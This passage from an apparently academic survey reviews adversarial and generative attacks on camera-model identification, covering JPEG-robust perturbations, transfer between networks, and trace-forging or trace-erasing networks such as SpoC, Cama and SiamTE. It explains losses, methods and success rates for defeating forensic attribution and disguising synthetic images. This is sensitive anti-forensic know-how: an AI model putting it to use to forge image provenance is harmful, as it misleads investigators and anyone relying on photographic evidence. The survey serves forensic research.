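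Barni and colleagues suggest that different networks learn similar features for a 5×5 median filter because it is easy to detect. Resizing leaves subtler evidence. Camera traces are also subtle, so resizing is the more relevant comparison, although nobody has tested this directly. Barni and colleagues also warn that the strong attack leaves visible marks in smooth areas, even though 40 dB sounds like a small change.

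In the first two rows for resizing, perturbations computed on the RAISE detector fooled the VISION detector 69.2% of the time, but the reverse attack almost never worked. Both detectors had the same architecture, so the training photographs must have affected what they learned, as Barni and colleagues also conclude. An analyst who trains on private photographs may therefore gain some protection without changing the network's design.

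JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, transferred even less. Its strong version reached 78.2% from RAISE to VISION on resizing, but no more than 1.6% in any other case. Barni and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. JSMA picks the pixels to which one network is most sensitive, and there is little reason to expect another network to be sensitive to the same ones. PGD may also overfit, though less. It follows one network's gradient more closely than FGSM does, yet against Andrews and colleagues' twelve-camera networks it produced the chosen camera's label slightly less often on average.

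### The same network with different classes

An attack can fail to transfer even to a nearly identical network. In *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) gave their attacker the analyst's architecture and training images and withheld only the list of classes. They used Dresden photographs altered with noise, Gaussian blur or a median filter, each at five strengths.

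Zhao and Stamm trained six architectures on each of three sets of classes. The first set had two classes, "unaltered" and "manipulated". The second had four, "unaltered" and one for each kind of manipulation. The third had sixteen, "unaltered" and one for each kind at each strength. The attacker always aimed to make the network classify images as "unaltered".

With 100 repeated FGSM steps, the attack fooled the network it was computed on in 87% of cases for two-class networks, 95% for four-class networks and 98% for sixteen-class networks, averaged over the architectures. Zhao and Stamm then ran the images made to fool each two-class network through the four-class and sixteen-class networks of the same architecture, and the success rate was zero in all twelve tests.

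A network with only two classes, altered and unaltered, can use any sign of processing to separate them, but one that has to tell a weak blur from a stronger one needs finer measurements, which may expose a perturbation that hides only the general signs. The manipulations also included added noise with a standard deviation as low as 0.5, so a network with a separate class for noise may have recognised the perturbation as noise. Since Zhao and Stamm trained every network from scratch, part of the difference could come from retraining alone.

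Attackers face the same problem in camera identification, because there is no standard list of cameras. An analyst may train on ten camera models or on hundreds, and someone outside the laboratory can't tell which. Andrews and colleagues found that doubling the number of cameras reduced the targeted success of PGD from 58.3% to zero, which suggests that this matters for camera classifiers too. But untargeted errors became more common with the larger set, probably because a perturbed image had more wrong cameras to resemble.

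### Attempts to make perturbations transfer

If boundary-hugging perturbations fail because they barely work on the attacker's own network, the attacker can continue past the boundary. Barni's chapter describes a simple way to do this. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Instead of stopping when the wrong class has the higher logit, the attack continues until

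z_wrong − z_right > c,

where c is a margin that the attacker sets. A larger c takes the image further into the region of the wrong answer, so a small shift in the boundary no longer rescues the analyst. Simply adding distortion is less reliable, because a lower PSNR does not guarantee that the image has moved further in the right direction.

With a large enough margin, perturbations computed on VGG-16 fooled the detector with the constrained first layer in up to 96.6% of cases for median filtering, 92.2% for added noise and 64.4% for resizing. Larger margins changed the images more, and resizing again needed more distortion than the other tasks. Attacks in forensics therefore fail to transfer partly because researchers usually make only the smallest change that fools the known network. These detectors had only two classes, though, and a camera classifier with ten or more has more possible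 outputs that would count as failures for a targeted attack.

Methods borrowed from object recognition helped less. The translation-invariant attack often transfers better between object classifiers, but against camera classifiers it lowered the success rate even in the white-box case, where the attack uses the target network's own gradient. Against Bondi and colleagues' network, it succeeded on only 31.7% of images, compared with 96.8% for PGD. The attack computes the gradient over shifted copies of the image, which in effect blurs it. This cancels fine patterns such as checkerboards, which reverse sign when shifted by one pixel, and small forensic networks depend heavily on such detail. The attack still succeeded on 87.9% of images against Xception, which takes in a larger area and does not suppress the scene.

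Against Tuama and colleagues' network, the translation-invariant attack succeeded on 31.2% of images with Bondi and colleagues' gradient and 35.1% with Xception's. The rate hardly depended on which network supplied the gradient, and the attacked network was the least accurate of the four. These successes look like transfer, but the network may instead tend to assign images with this kind of disturbance to certain cameras. A separate baseline for each network and target would show which explanation is right.

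Cozzolino and colleagues also computed each perturbation on three networks at once and tested it on the fourth. The perturbations usually failed, although one that fools three networks should be more likely to fool another. PGD's success rate was 20.3% on Tuama and colleagues' network, 9.2% on Bondi and colleagues', 1.2% on Xception and 0.5% on InceptionV3. The average success rate across PGD, GAP and the translation-invariant attack was 10.3%, practically the same as chance.

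Adv-Cam-Id was the only one of the four attacks to exceed chance on every unknown network, with success rates from 24.1% to 58.8% after compression. It needs a known classifier for training, but its generator learns from many images and includes a stage that imitates a camera's colour filter array. Cozzolino and colleagues' own generator, trained without any of the four classifiers, succeeded 55.6% to 73.4% of the time.

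## Perturbations optimised to survive compression

FGSM and PGD attacks normally compute the gradient as if the classifier will receive exactly the image the attacker sends. An attacker who expects a platform to compress the image first can treat JPEG as an extra layer in front of the network and compute the gradient through both, but JPEG's rounding makes this difficult.

### Smooth stand-ins for rounding

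Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the operations between the pixels and the loss. JPEG's colour conversion and cosine transform have nonzero slopes, but the slope of rounding is zero except exactly halfway between whole numbers, where the output jumps. For example, coefficients of 1.2 and 1.3 quantisation steps both round to 1, so changing one to the other has no effect on the output. One factor of zero makes the whole product zero, so the attacker cannot use the gradient to decide how to change the pixels.

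*Shield* (2018), which proposes JPEG as a defence for object classifiers, mentions this as an obstacle for attackers. But Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, had already found a way around it. They replaced rounding with a smooth approximation:

r(x) = [x] + (x − [x])³,

where [x] is the nearest whole number to x. For 1.2 this gives 1.008 with a slope of 0.12, and for 1.4 it gives 1.064 with a slope of 0.48. The slope is largest near the halfway points, where a small push is most likely to tip a coefficient to the next whole number. The result never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125.

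At exact whole numbers, however, the slope is still zero. This could weaken the gradient for a photograph that a camera has already saved as a JPEG, because its coefficients lie close to whole multiples of their quantisation steps. The straight-through estimator avoids this by rounding normally when computing the output and using a slope of 1 when computing the gradient. That slope is wrong for any single coefficient but right on average when coefficients are spread evenly between multiples of the step.

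Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCloak-JPEG*, use this estimator to perturb photographs of faces so that image generators cannot learn to imitate the person. They measured a gradient of exactly zero at every pixel with ordinary JPEG, and a non-zero gradient at every pixel with the estimator. Shin and Song had used a differentiable JPEG for the same purpose nine years earlier, although the *MetaCloak-JPEG* paper describes its work as the first to make perturbations resist JPEG in this way.

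Other stand-ins include a Fourier series and, as *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) notes, random noise as wide as one quantisation step. In *Differentiable JPEG* (2024), Reich, Debnath and colleagues reviewed the existing versions and built one whose output was on average 3.47 dB closer to real JPEG than that of the best earlier version. Closeness alone is not enough, because a perfect copy of rounding would again have a slope of zero.

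### One perturbation for many compressions

An attacker rarely knows which quality or image size a platform will use. They can look for a perturbation δ that works well on average:

maximise E[J(C(x + δ), y)], with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

Here C is a randomly chosen combination of resizing and JPEG compression, with a smooth function in place of rounding, and E is the average over those choices. J is the classifier's loss for the true camera y. At each step the attacker samples some versions of C, averages the loss gradients over them and updates the image as in PGD.

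Optimising a perturbation for a single quality is risky because the same change can round differently at another. In the standard brightness table, the second coefficient in the first row has a step of 22 at quality 25 and 6 at quality 75. If the coefficient starts at zero, a perturbation of 12 becomes 22 at quality 25 but stays at 12 at quality 75. A perturbation of 10 disappears at quality 25 and becomes 12 at quality 75.

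Shin and Song measured how much this matters on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They attacked ResNet-50, an object classifier they had full access to, and tried to make it output one chosen class out of 1,000. No pixel value could change by more than seven grey levels. The table shows the targeted success rates after real JPEG compression.

| Gradient computed through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
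|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four versions | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The combined attack gave more weight to the versions it was fooling least. It needed a slightly larger change than the ordinary attack, with an RMS of 2.9 grey levels instead of 2.6.

Tighter limits on the perturbation made compression harder to overcome. Shin and Song also ran untargeted attacks that could change each value by at most one grey level. At quality 25, the network's accuracy was 60.2% without an attack, 52.0% under the ordinary attack and 27.9% under the combined attack. Optimising for quality 25 alone lowered it to 12.9%. When the limit is small, an attack prepared for every quality is much weaker at any one of them than an attack optimised for that quality alone.

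More recent attacks are designed to adapt to the compression that will be applied to the image. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) combine an attack designed to keep the change small with a search over compression settings. They report that the combined attack outperforms earlier JPEG-resistant attacks for the same amount of change.

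Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, trained a network to imitate all of a platform's image processing, including undisclosed steps. They uploaded 3,000 attacked images to Facebook, downloaded the copies and trained the network, which ended in a differentiable JPEG layer, to predict each copy from the image they had uploaded. Facebook had compressed most of the images at quality 92. The attack maximised a weighted sum of the classifier's loss before and after the simulated upload, because a perturbation designed only for the downloaded copy might fail on the file before upload.

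They tested the attack by uploading 200 images to Facebook, 100 to WeChat and 50 to QQ. They report that it improved the success rate over existing methods by more than 60% at best, with the clearest advantage for small perturbations. These were white-box attacks on object classifiers. The simulator's training images measured only 256 by 256 pixels, far below Facebook's size limit, so the simulator could not learn how Facebook resizes full-size photographs.

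Optimising through JPEG does not always restore an attack's full strength. *DRIFT* (2026) describes adversarial patches that disrupt models controlling robots. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and including JPEG in the optimisation raised it to 28.7%, still well below the rate without compression.

### Confining the change to coarse detail

Another approach is to keep the perturbation out of the fine detail that JPEG removes. Fardin and colleagues found that 56.5% of the energy in the highest frequencies survived compression at quality 50, compared with at least 95% in the lowest. They argue that an attack optimised through JPEG moves towards coarser patterns without being explicitly designed to, so the two approaches can lead to similar perturbations. Their perturbations outperformed an earlier method at all nine JPEG qualities tested, but this evidence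 is preliminary because they used only four images and measured the generator's error instead of the pictures it would produce after learning from them.

Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, make the perturbation coarser by repeatedly shrinking the attacked image and enlarging it to its original size while they compute the perturbation. They report that this smoothing helps the perturbation survive JPEG compression.

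However, attacks that work with frequencies do not always survive compression. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) compared attacks that made an object classifier label cats as dogs. SimBA-DCT, a version of the SimBA attack based on cosine patterns, failed after JPEG compression almost as often as plain SimBA did. Two other attacks, Square Attack and ECLIPSE, survived much more often.

### Perturbations that compression activates

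An attacker can also exploit the loss of fine detail. In *CAA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct images that an object classifier labels correctly until software scales or compresses them. Each image contains two perturbations. One is mostly coarse and causes the wrong label, while the other is mostly fine and cancels its effect. Scaling and JPEG compression remove much of the fine perturbation, so it no longer cancels the coarse one.

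Let a be the attack perturbation, h the one that hides it, and P the scaling and compression. The attacker has two aims:

- choose a to make the loss on P(x + a + h) as high as possible;
- choose h to make the loss on x + a + h as low as possible.

The sum a + h must stay within the overall limit on pixel change. Zou and colleagues optimise the two perturbations in separate stages because optimising them together worked poorly. They first train a generator to produce the perturbation a under varying qualities and sizes. During this training, they add the photograph's own fine detail to the image to make the perturbation more resilient, since some fine detail survives compression and can weaken the attack. They then compute h for each image so that the classifier's internal features match those of the original before processing and those of the attacked image afterwards.

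They tested the method on ImageNet, using one photograph from each class, and computed the perturbations on different networks from the ones they attacked. Against networks trained to resist attacks, the images fooled the classifier 96.3% of the time after processing. Before processing, these networks labelled over 84% of the images correctly. The attack was hidden less reliably on ordinary networks, which labelled an average of just over 63% correctly before processing. Without h, the success rate across both kinds of network was 92.8% after processing, but only 7.2% of the images were labelled correctly beforehand.

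Zou and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 grey levels per pixel value, far more than the 1.3 that Güera and colleagues preferred for cameras. The attack also depends on scaling, which object classifiers commonly use to bring every picture to a fixed size. Camera classifiers usually take crops instead, because scaling damages the camera trace. Against them, the attack would more likely be triggered by a platform's processing before the analyst receives the image.

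### The conflict with camera classifiers

Shin and Song, Liu and colleagues, and Zou and colleagues all attacked object classifiers, not camera classifiers. Object classifiers use the coarse detail that JPEG preserves. Many camera classifiers filter that detail out first, so they may also remove the part of a perturbation that survives compression.

A simple filter shows how large this conflict is. Suppose the classifier's first layer subtracts each pixel from the average of its four nearest neighbours. For each brightness pattern, the table lists the minimum strength needed to survive compression and how much of that strength remains after the filter. The values are for a smooth area compressed at quality 75 with the standard quantisation table, leaving out the rounding of pixel values. The striped patterns vary in only one direction.

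| Pattern | Weakest RMS change that survives | Strength after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block lighter or darker | 0.5 grey levels | 0% |
| Stripes repeating every 16 pixels | 0.4 | 4% |
| Stripes repeating every 8 pixels | 0.3 | 15% |
| Stripes repeating every 4 pixels | 0.8 | 50% |
| Finest pattern in both directions | 3.1 | 192% |

The conflict is strongest at the two extremes. In between, a pattern that repeats every four pixels can survive JPEG with an RMS change of less than one grey level, and half its strength still reaches the rest of the network. An attacker who optimises through both JPEG and the classifier could find this middle range.

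Resizing changes which patterns are useful. WhatsApp's 2016 limit would have shrunk one phone's pictures to 38% of their width. At that size, the four-pixel pattern is too fine for the image to represent, but the eight-pixel pattern repeats about every three pixels, and about 74% of its strength passes the filter instead of 15%. Shrinking can therefore move a coarse perturbation into the detail that a camera classifier uses, although the perturbation must still survive the JPEG compression that follows.

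The classifier also has to work on compressed images. Hadwiger and Riess's network, trained on artificially degraded photographs, still identified the camera for most Twitter copies, so the traces it used must have survived Twitter's processing. A perturbation of the same kind of detail might survive too. The conflict is probably greatest for networks trained only on original photographs, but the one Hadwiger and Riess tested was already close to guessing on platform copies, so an attack could lower its accuracy only slightly.

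Some camera traces, such as vignetting, are also coarse. In experiments by Andrews and colleagues, networks given unfiltered images were about as accurate as those given only fine detail. *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (2024) cites a method that used chromatic aberration, a slight misalignment of colours caused by the lens, to identify the source phone with 86% to 87% accuracy.

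These traces may be hard to change with a small perturbation. JPEG would preserve a gradual brightening of the corners, but a network that examines small patches could hardly distinguish it from the lighting in the scene. Correcting chromatic aberration means moving coloured edges, which can require large changes to the pixels beside them.

Andrews and colleagues also tested an attack that alters only high frequencies, using a generator trained to imitate a chosen camera. Against ResNet-50 networks trained to identify twelve cameras, it succeeded on 8.4% of images when the network used unfiltered photographs, and on 19.1% to 36.5% when one of four filters left only fine detail. They conclude that an attacker has to change coarse traces as well. Their results for VGG-16 are less clear, because the attack succeeded on 30.1% of images with unfiltered photographs, slightly more than with two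 of the four filters. They did not compress the images after the attack, so the experiment supports the existence of coarse traces but does not show that an attack on them would survive a platform's compression.

The closest test on compressed images is Cozzolino and colleagues' comparison of PGD with the translation-invariant attack, which blurs the gradient. In the white-box case, blurring weakened the attack far more against Bondi and colleagues' network than against Xception. Coarser perturbations can therefore fool a known camera classifier, but how much less effective they are depends heavily on the network. Neither attack included JPEG in its optimisation, so the comparison does not show how much effectiveness an attacker could recover by including it.

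The tools for that experiment already exist in image forensics. *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) simulates a photo-sharing service by halving an image's width and height and then applying a differentiable version of JPEG. The paper uses this simulation to optimise a camera's internal processing together with the forensic analysis, but an attacker could place the same simulation in front of a camera classifier.

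## Networks that replace or erase camera traces

FGSM and PGD compute a separate perturbation for each photograph by following one classifier's gradient. An attacker can instead train a network on thousands of images to rewrite camera traces, then pass any photograph through it. The output may carry the trace of a chosen camera or no recognisable trace. If the network has learned what a camera's trace looks like, and not just what one classifier responds to, its output should also fool classifiers the attacker has never seen.

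Most of these attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator alters images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the altered images from genuine photographs. After training, the attacker keeps only the generator, which alters an image in a single pass instead of PGD's repeated gradient steps. Because the generator applies the same small filters everywhere, it can process a photograph of any size, and the attacker doesn't need to know where the analyst will cut patches.

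### Rebuilding two thirds of the colour values

In *Mislgan*, Chen, Zhao and Stamm (2018) trained a GAN to falsify a photograph's camera model and fooled a CNN classifier with 98% probability. In *Generative Adversarial Attacks Against Deep-Learning-Based Camera Model Identification*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2019) extended the attack to classifiers whose weights the attacker does not have. Cozzolino and colleagues include this extended version in their comparison as Adv-Cam-Id.

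The attack first removes the source camera's interpolation. In *Anti Forensic Attacks Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Stamm describes this step as a colour filter array simulated in software, which keeps one colour value at each pixel and discards the other two. The generator then fills in the discarded values in the style of the target camera. If the simulated array lines up with the filters on the original sensor, the discarded values are the ones the camera had interpolated. The remaining values still carry the effects of the camera's gamma correction and JPEG compression, so the generator may have to change these values too.

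Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α × (average absolute change) + β × (discriminator loss) + γ × (camera loss).

The first term keeps the output close to the input. The second falls when the discriminator classifies the output as a genuine photograph, and the third, the camera loss, falls as a camera classifier gives the target camera a higher probability. The camera loss serves the same purpose as the loss in a targeted FGSM attack, but its gradient adjusts the generator's weights instead of one image's pixels. Each target camera needs its own generator.

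In the white-box version, the attacker computes the camera loss with the analyst's own classifier. An attacker who can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs trains a substitute classifier on those outputs and computes the loss with it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report success in both settings.

Stamm reports a success rate of 98.5%, with a PSNR above 45 dB and a structural similarity (a quality score that is 1 for identical images) above 0.98. The attack also worked on photographs from cameras missing from the generator's training data. At 45 dB, the RMS change is about 1.4 grey levels, close to the FGSM step that Güera and colleagues preferred.

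Stamm mentions no test on recompressed images, and a change this small would be vulnerable to recompression. Cozzolino and colleagues compressed the output of their version, and it still beat chance against every network it had not trained on. However, their change was about five times as large as in Stamm's results, because they stopped the generator's training at a PSNR of about 31 dB to match the other attacks. A trained generator can also damage unfamiliar images much more than familiar ones. On images from two other generators, both absent from its training, the PSNR dropped as low as 24.6 dB, an RMS change of 15 grey levels.

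### Giving a synthetic image a camera's trace

Adv-Cam-Id learns from a camera classifier, either the analyst's or a substitute. Cozzolino and colleagues designed SpoC, short for "spoofing camera fingerprints", to work without a classifier. The attacker needs only photographs from the target camera to disguise synthetic images.

SpoC's generator first blurs the image very slightly to remove fine artefacts of synthesis. Seven convolutional layers then compute a change, which the generator adds to the image. Two other networks guide the generator's training.

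One is a discriminator, which receives the pixel colours and the differences between neighbouring pixels, which bring out fine detail. It has to distinguish genuine photographs taken by the target camera from both the rewritten images and the original synthetic ones. This teaches the generator to remove signs of synthesis and add the camera's trace.

The other is an embedder, a network that turns each image into 512 numbers so that photographs from the same camera model get similar numbers. Cozzolino and colleagues trained it beforehand on 20,394 photographs from 600 camera models. For each target camera, they averaged the numbers from genuine photographs to get a reference point. Let d be a rewritten image's distance from that point and d₀ the average distance of genuine photographs. The main part of the embedder's loss is

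max(0, d − d₀ + 0.01).

If d₀ is 0.20, an image at a distance of 0.25 has a loss of 0.06, and one at 0.19 has a loss of zero. The generator therefore only has to bring an image slightly closer to the reference point than a typical genuine photograph is.

The full loss is the sum of this, a penalty for changing the image, and the discriminator loss weighted by 0.1. The penalty combines the absolute pixel change with a small term for changes in the features that an object-recognition network detects.

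Cozzolino and colleagues trained one SpoC generator for each of the ten cameras in the 2018 challenge, using 400 photographs per camera and 100,000 synthetic images from five image generators. They then tested SpoC in the same way as the gradient attacks, with the same five target cameras and compression. The last two columns below give the targeted success rates on images from the five image generators used in training and from two others.

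| Classifier | Accuracy on genuine photographs | SpoC, familiar generators | SpoC, unfamiliar generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuama | 74.1% | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| Bondi | 87.1% | 64.7% | 48.4% |
| Xception | 97.0% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| InceptionV3 | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

On the familiar generators, SpoC's success rate is 73% to 76% of each network's accuracy on genuine photographs. The better a network recognises real cameras, the more often SpoC fools it, which is consistent with SpoC imitating the traces themselves. This pattern is weaker for unfamiliar generators, where SpoC's success rate against Bondi and colleagues' network is only 56% of the network's accuracy. By contrast, the transferred gradient attacks mostly did best against Tuama and colleagues' network, the least accurate of the four.

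Cozzolino and colleagues describe a single split of the challenge photographs, so SpoC and the classifiers may have learned each camera from the same 400 pictures, an advantage that a real attacker would lack.

They also trained SpoC without each of its guiding networks in turn. Without the embedder, success rates were 47.9% to 70.4%, with the largest drop on Xception, from 81.4% to 66.7%. The full version scored somewhat differently in this experiment than in the main one. Without the discriminator, success fell to between 6.8% and 13.2% on every network except the one by Tuama and colleagues, where it was 48.1%. But the generator trained without the discriminator barely altered the images (PSNR was 49.7 dB instead of 31.7 dB), so it is unclear whether the embedder alone would have worked with a larger change.

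SpoC also fooled detectors of synthetic images that it had not been trained against. Five detectors recognised 76% to almost 100% of the images from familiar generators before the attack, and 4% to 46% afterwards. Fooling both a detector and a camera classifier with the same image was harder. SpoC did so with 31% to 71% of images from familiar generators, depending on the pair of networks.

### SpoC after compression at social-media qualities

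The main test used each target camera's own quantisation table, which may round an image only lightly, so Cozzolino and colleagues also varied the JPEG quality. At qualities from 70 to 75, the range they consider typical of social networks, the three classifiers that remained accurate after retraining on compressed images still attributed more than half of SpoC's images to the target camera.

As long as the test averaged the same five targets as the main experiment, a success rate above 50% must come largely from SpoC's changes. If compression alone made the classifier attribute every image to the same target camera, the success rate would be 100% for that target and zero for the other four, an average of 20%.

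The attack on synthetic-image detectors also survived compression. A detector based on Xception recognised all the synthetic images before the attack at every quality shown, but its detection rate dropped sharply afterwards, even under heavy compression.

These tests involved compression alone, without resizing, and used synthetic images, which have no true camera trace to compete with the false one.

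### Rewriting coarse and fine traces separately

Andrews and colleagues disguise real photographs. They argue that earlier attacks concentrate on fine detail and neglect coarse traces such as vignetting. They suspect that a network given both the image and its fine detail, as SpoC's discriminator is, learns to rely almost entirely on the fine detail, because the scene does not obscure the camera traces there.

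Their system, Cama (short for "conditional adversarial camera model anonymizer"), uses one generator for all target cameras. Cama first reduces the photograph to a colour-filter mosaic and interpolates the missing values again, to remove the original demosaicing. The generator then receives the resulting image with one extra channel per camera, filled with ones for the target camera and zeros for the others.

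Cama's discriminator begins with a constrained layer that suppresses scene content. It is trained on genuine photographs, rewritten photographs, and genuine photographs labeled with the wrong camera. It learns to reject the mislabeled photographs, so a trace that looks authentic but belongs to another camera does not pass.

A third component, the evaluator, deals with coarse and fine traces separately. It splits the image x into a noise residual x_H and the remainder, x_L = x − x_H, and passes each to its own ResNet-18 classifier. If these give the target camera probabilities p_H and p_L, the loss is

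−½ log(p_H × p_L).

When p_L and p_H are both 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If p_L falls to 0.01 while p_H stays at 0.9, the loss rises to 2.36, so a convincing fine trace cannot make up for an unconvincing coarse one. The generator's total loss is the discriminator loss, plus 10 times the average absolute pixel change, plus 0.01 times the evaluator loss.

Andrews and colleagues tested Cama on the same twelve-camera networks as the gradient attacks. The attacker again knew only six of the cameras and had 2,508 photographs from them. For comparison, the researchers built their own versions of SpoC and of Chen, Zhao and Stamm's attack, and set all three attacks to about 35 dB. The table gives targeted success rates, averaged over six ways of preparing the image for the analyst's network.

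| Analyst's network | Chen, Zhao and Stamm's attack | SpoC | Cama |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 26.7% | 66.8% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 21.1% | 66.0% | 83.0% |
| DenseNet-100 | 23.5% | 74.1% | 92.7% |
| VGG-16 | 41.9% | 74.3% | 95.4% |

Cama's evaluator uses ResNet-18, so the other three rows measure transfer to unseen architectures. PGD and FGSM succeeded in about 3% to 6% of cases against the same kinds of network. Cama was also far less sensitive to cameras the attacker did not know about. When Andrews and colleagues increased the number of cameras from six to twelve, Cama's success rate fell from 89.7% to 83.0% against ResNet-50 and from 98.2% to 92.7% against DenseNet-100, but hardly changed against VGG-16.

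Photographs from the six cameras the attacker had not trained on were no harder to disguise. Cama's average success rate on them ranged from 89.8% to 96.2% against the three unseen architectures.

The differences between the three attacks support the argument about coarse traces. On unfiltered photographs, Cama succeeded against ResNet-50 92.6% of the time, SpoC 62.7%, and Chen, Zhao and Stamm's high-frequency attack 8.4%. The comparison does not rank the original systems, though, because SpoC was designed for synthetic images, and Andrews and colleagues rebuilt both SpoC and Chen, Zhao and Stamm's attack with one generator for all target cameras instead of one for each.

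They report no test in which they recompressed Cama's output. Its success rates therefore apply to photographs that reach the analyst without further processing.

### Erasing the trace without choosing a new one

Someone who only wants to hide which camera they used can erase its trace instead of imitating another camera. Chen, Xiong and colleagues trained a network called SiamTE ("Siamese trace erasing") to remove the trace and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. Training is difficult because nobody has versions of photographs without their camera traces for the network to learn from.

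They start from the idea that photographs by different cameras should become harder to tell apart as their traces disappear. During training, the network processes four patches at a time, each from a different camera model. Its loss has three parts:

- **Similarity.** A network trained to recognise cameras converts the four cleaned patches into lists of features. The loss grows with the distance between these lists, once the distance exceeds a set margin.
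- **Fidelity.** The loss penalises changes to pixel values, but only those above a threshold of 3. Smaller changes are free, which leaves room to remove a faint trace.
- **Cross identity.** The part removed from one patch should be that camera's trace and nothing else. Training therefore adds it to a cleaned patch from another camera and checks whether a classifier names the camera the trace came from.

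On the 550 challenge photographs, SiamTE lowered ResNet50's accuracy to 20.4% and DenseNet201's to 28.1%, where guessing would give 10%. It changed pixel values by an average of 2.0 grey levels, the same as the stronger gradient attack.

SiamTE was only slightly better than that attack against these networks, but its advantage was much larger on a test that uses no neural network. For that test, Chen, Xiong and colleagues extracted noise residuals with a hand-designed filter and averaged them into a fingerprint for each camera model. They then used peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) to measure how strongly each photograph matched its own camera model's fingerprint. A higher PCE means a stronger match. The last column of the table gives NIQE, an image-quality score that needs no original for comparison and is lower for better images.

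| Treatment | ResNet50 accuracy | Average PCE | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 1,307 | 3.08 |
| JPEG quality 50 | 91.3% | 184 | 3.51 |
| Gradient attack, strength 2 | 21.1% | 751 | 3.93 |
| SiamTE | 20.4% | 156 | 3.68 |

The gradient attack fooled the network but left more than half of the PCE score. JPEG compression weakened the fingerprint, but the network stayed mostly accurate. Only SiamTE did well on both tests, removing 88% of the PCE score.

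SiamTE also worked on cameras it had not been trained on. Chen, Xiong and colleagues tested it on 1,500 VISION photographs from 30 camera models, 28 of which were not in its training data. They used ResNet50 features to sort the photographs into 30 groups, then labelled each group with its most common camera. SiamTE reduced the share of correctly labelled photographs from 56.8% to 23.4%. JPEG compression at quality 30 reduced it to 26.6% but changed the pixels much more.

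Without the fidelity term in the loss, ResNet50's accuracy fell to 10.9%, close to guessing, but the average change grew to 17.7 grey levels. Without the cross-identity term, accuracy was equally low and the change stayed at 2.0 levels, but the photographs had visible artefacts that could reveal the attack. The published version keeps both terms, so it erases less of the camera trace but produces a cleaner picture.

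Chen, Xiong and colleagues used JPEG only as a comparison method for erasing traces, and did not report compressing SiamTE's output. Compression cannot restore a trace that the network has removed, and would usually weaken what remains. But SiamTE was trained using features from a ResNet, so some of its effect may be specific to the classifier. Compression might cancel that part, much as it cancels small gradient perturbations.

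Another weakness of erasing camera traces, as Andrews and colleagues point out, is that an analyst can notice they are missing. Erasure therefore does not help someone who wants to pass a picture off as an ordinary photograph from another camera.

### Why a rewritten trace might survive, and what it costs

A forged camera trace could survive compression as well as a real one, but no better. If a generator reproduced the trace perfectly, a classifier could not distinguish the forgery from the camera's genuine photographs, so after compression it would attribute both to that camera equally often.

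How well a forged camera trace works after compression depends on the classifier. When Hadwiger and Riess trained their network only on originals, its accuracy on platform copies was close to chance, so even a perfect forgery would rarely be attributed to the target camera. A classifier trained on degraded photographs learns to use the camera evidence that remains after compression, which a faithful imitation would also contain.

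Gradient noise has no such connection to the camera. It is tailored to the weights of one network, which change when an analyst retrains on compressed images. This explanation is consistent with SpoC's success against classifiers that Cozzolino and colleagues had retrained this way.

SpoC may also succeed partly because it makes a large change to the image. At 31.4 dB, its RMS change is 6.9 grey levels, large enough for part of it to survive JPEG rounding at quality 75, whether or not it imitates a camera. Cozzolino and colleagues did not include gradient attacks in their test at different JPEG qualities, so the test does not separate the effect of imitating a camera from that of making a large change.

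Resizing could remove a forged trace along with the real one, because a much smaller copy cannot preserve the fine regularities that demosaicing leaves. Coarser traces such as vignetting would survive, which may favour Cama's approach, but nobody has tested Cama on resized images.

These attacks can degrade an image more than the smallest gradient perturbations do. Cama's PSNR of 35.7 dB corresponds to an RMS change of 4.2 grey levels, about three times the 1.4 levels in Stamm's results. SpoC's change is even larger, although Cozzolino and colleagues saw no clear artefacts in their examples. Distortion is also less of a risk for a synthetic image, because there is no original photograph to compare it with.

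### Later methods

*Adversarial Analysis for Source Camera Identification* (2020) argues that existing attacks fit noise to each image separately and so never learn the camera's fingerprint. It introduces two attacks that use the fingerprint, "fingerprint copy-move" and "joint feature-based auto-learning", and reports that both transfer very well to unknown samples. The claim is consistent with the results for SpoC and Cama, which also learn a camera's trace from many images.

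Other researchers have used camera-trace generators to attack different forensic tools. *Attacking Image Splicing Detection and Localization Algorithms Using Synthetic Traces* (2022) targets software that finds regions pasted in from another picture. Its generator first learns to imitate randomly chosen camera models, then trains against splicing detectors. The first stage made the final attack more effective, so learning camera traces appears to be useful beyond camera identification. *Neural noiseprint transfer* attacks the noiseprint, a camera-model fingerprint that a neural network extracts and several forensic methods use.

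Since 2023, attackers have also been able to erase camera traces with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) compares two diffusion-based methods with SiamTE and an ordinary denoiser. In one example, three forgery detectors found nothing after the diffusion treatment, while two others still responded but less accurately. These detectors look for edited regions, so the results do not measure how well the treatment hides a camera model.

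In *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) tested camera-model identification on photographs they had passed through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, without adding noise or requesting any change. The copy looks almost identical to the original, but it loses much of its camera trace because the decoder regenerates every pixel. They report that this strongly undermined current camera-model classifiers. Anyone with the public software can do this without training a network or choosing a classifier to attack.

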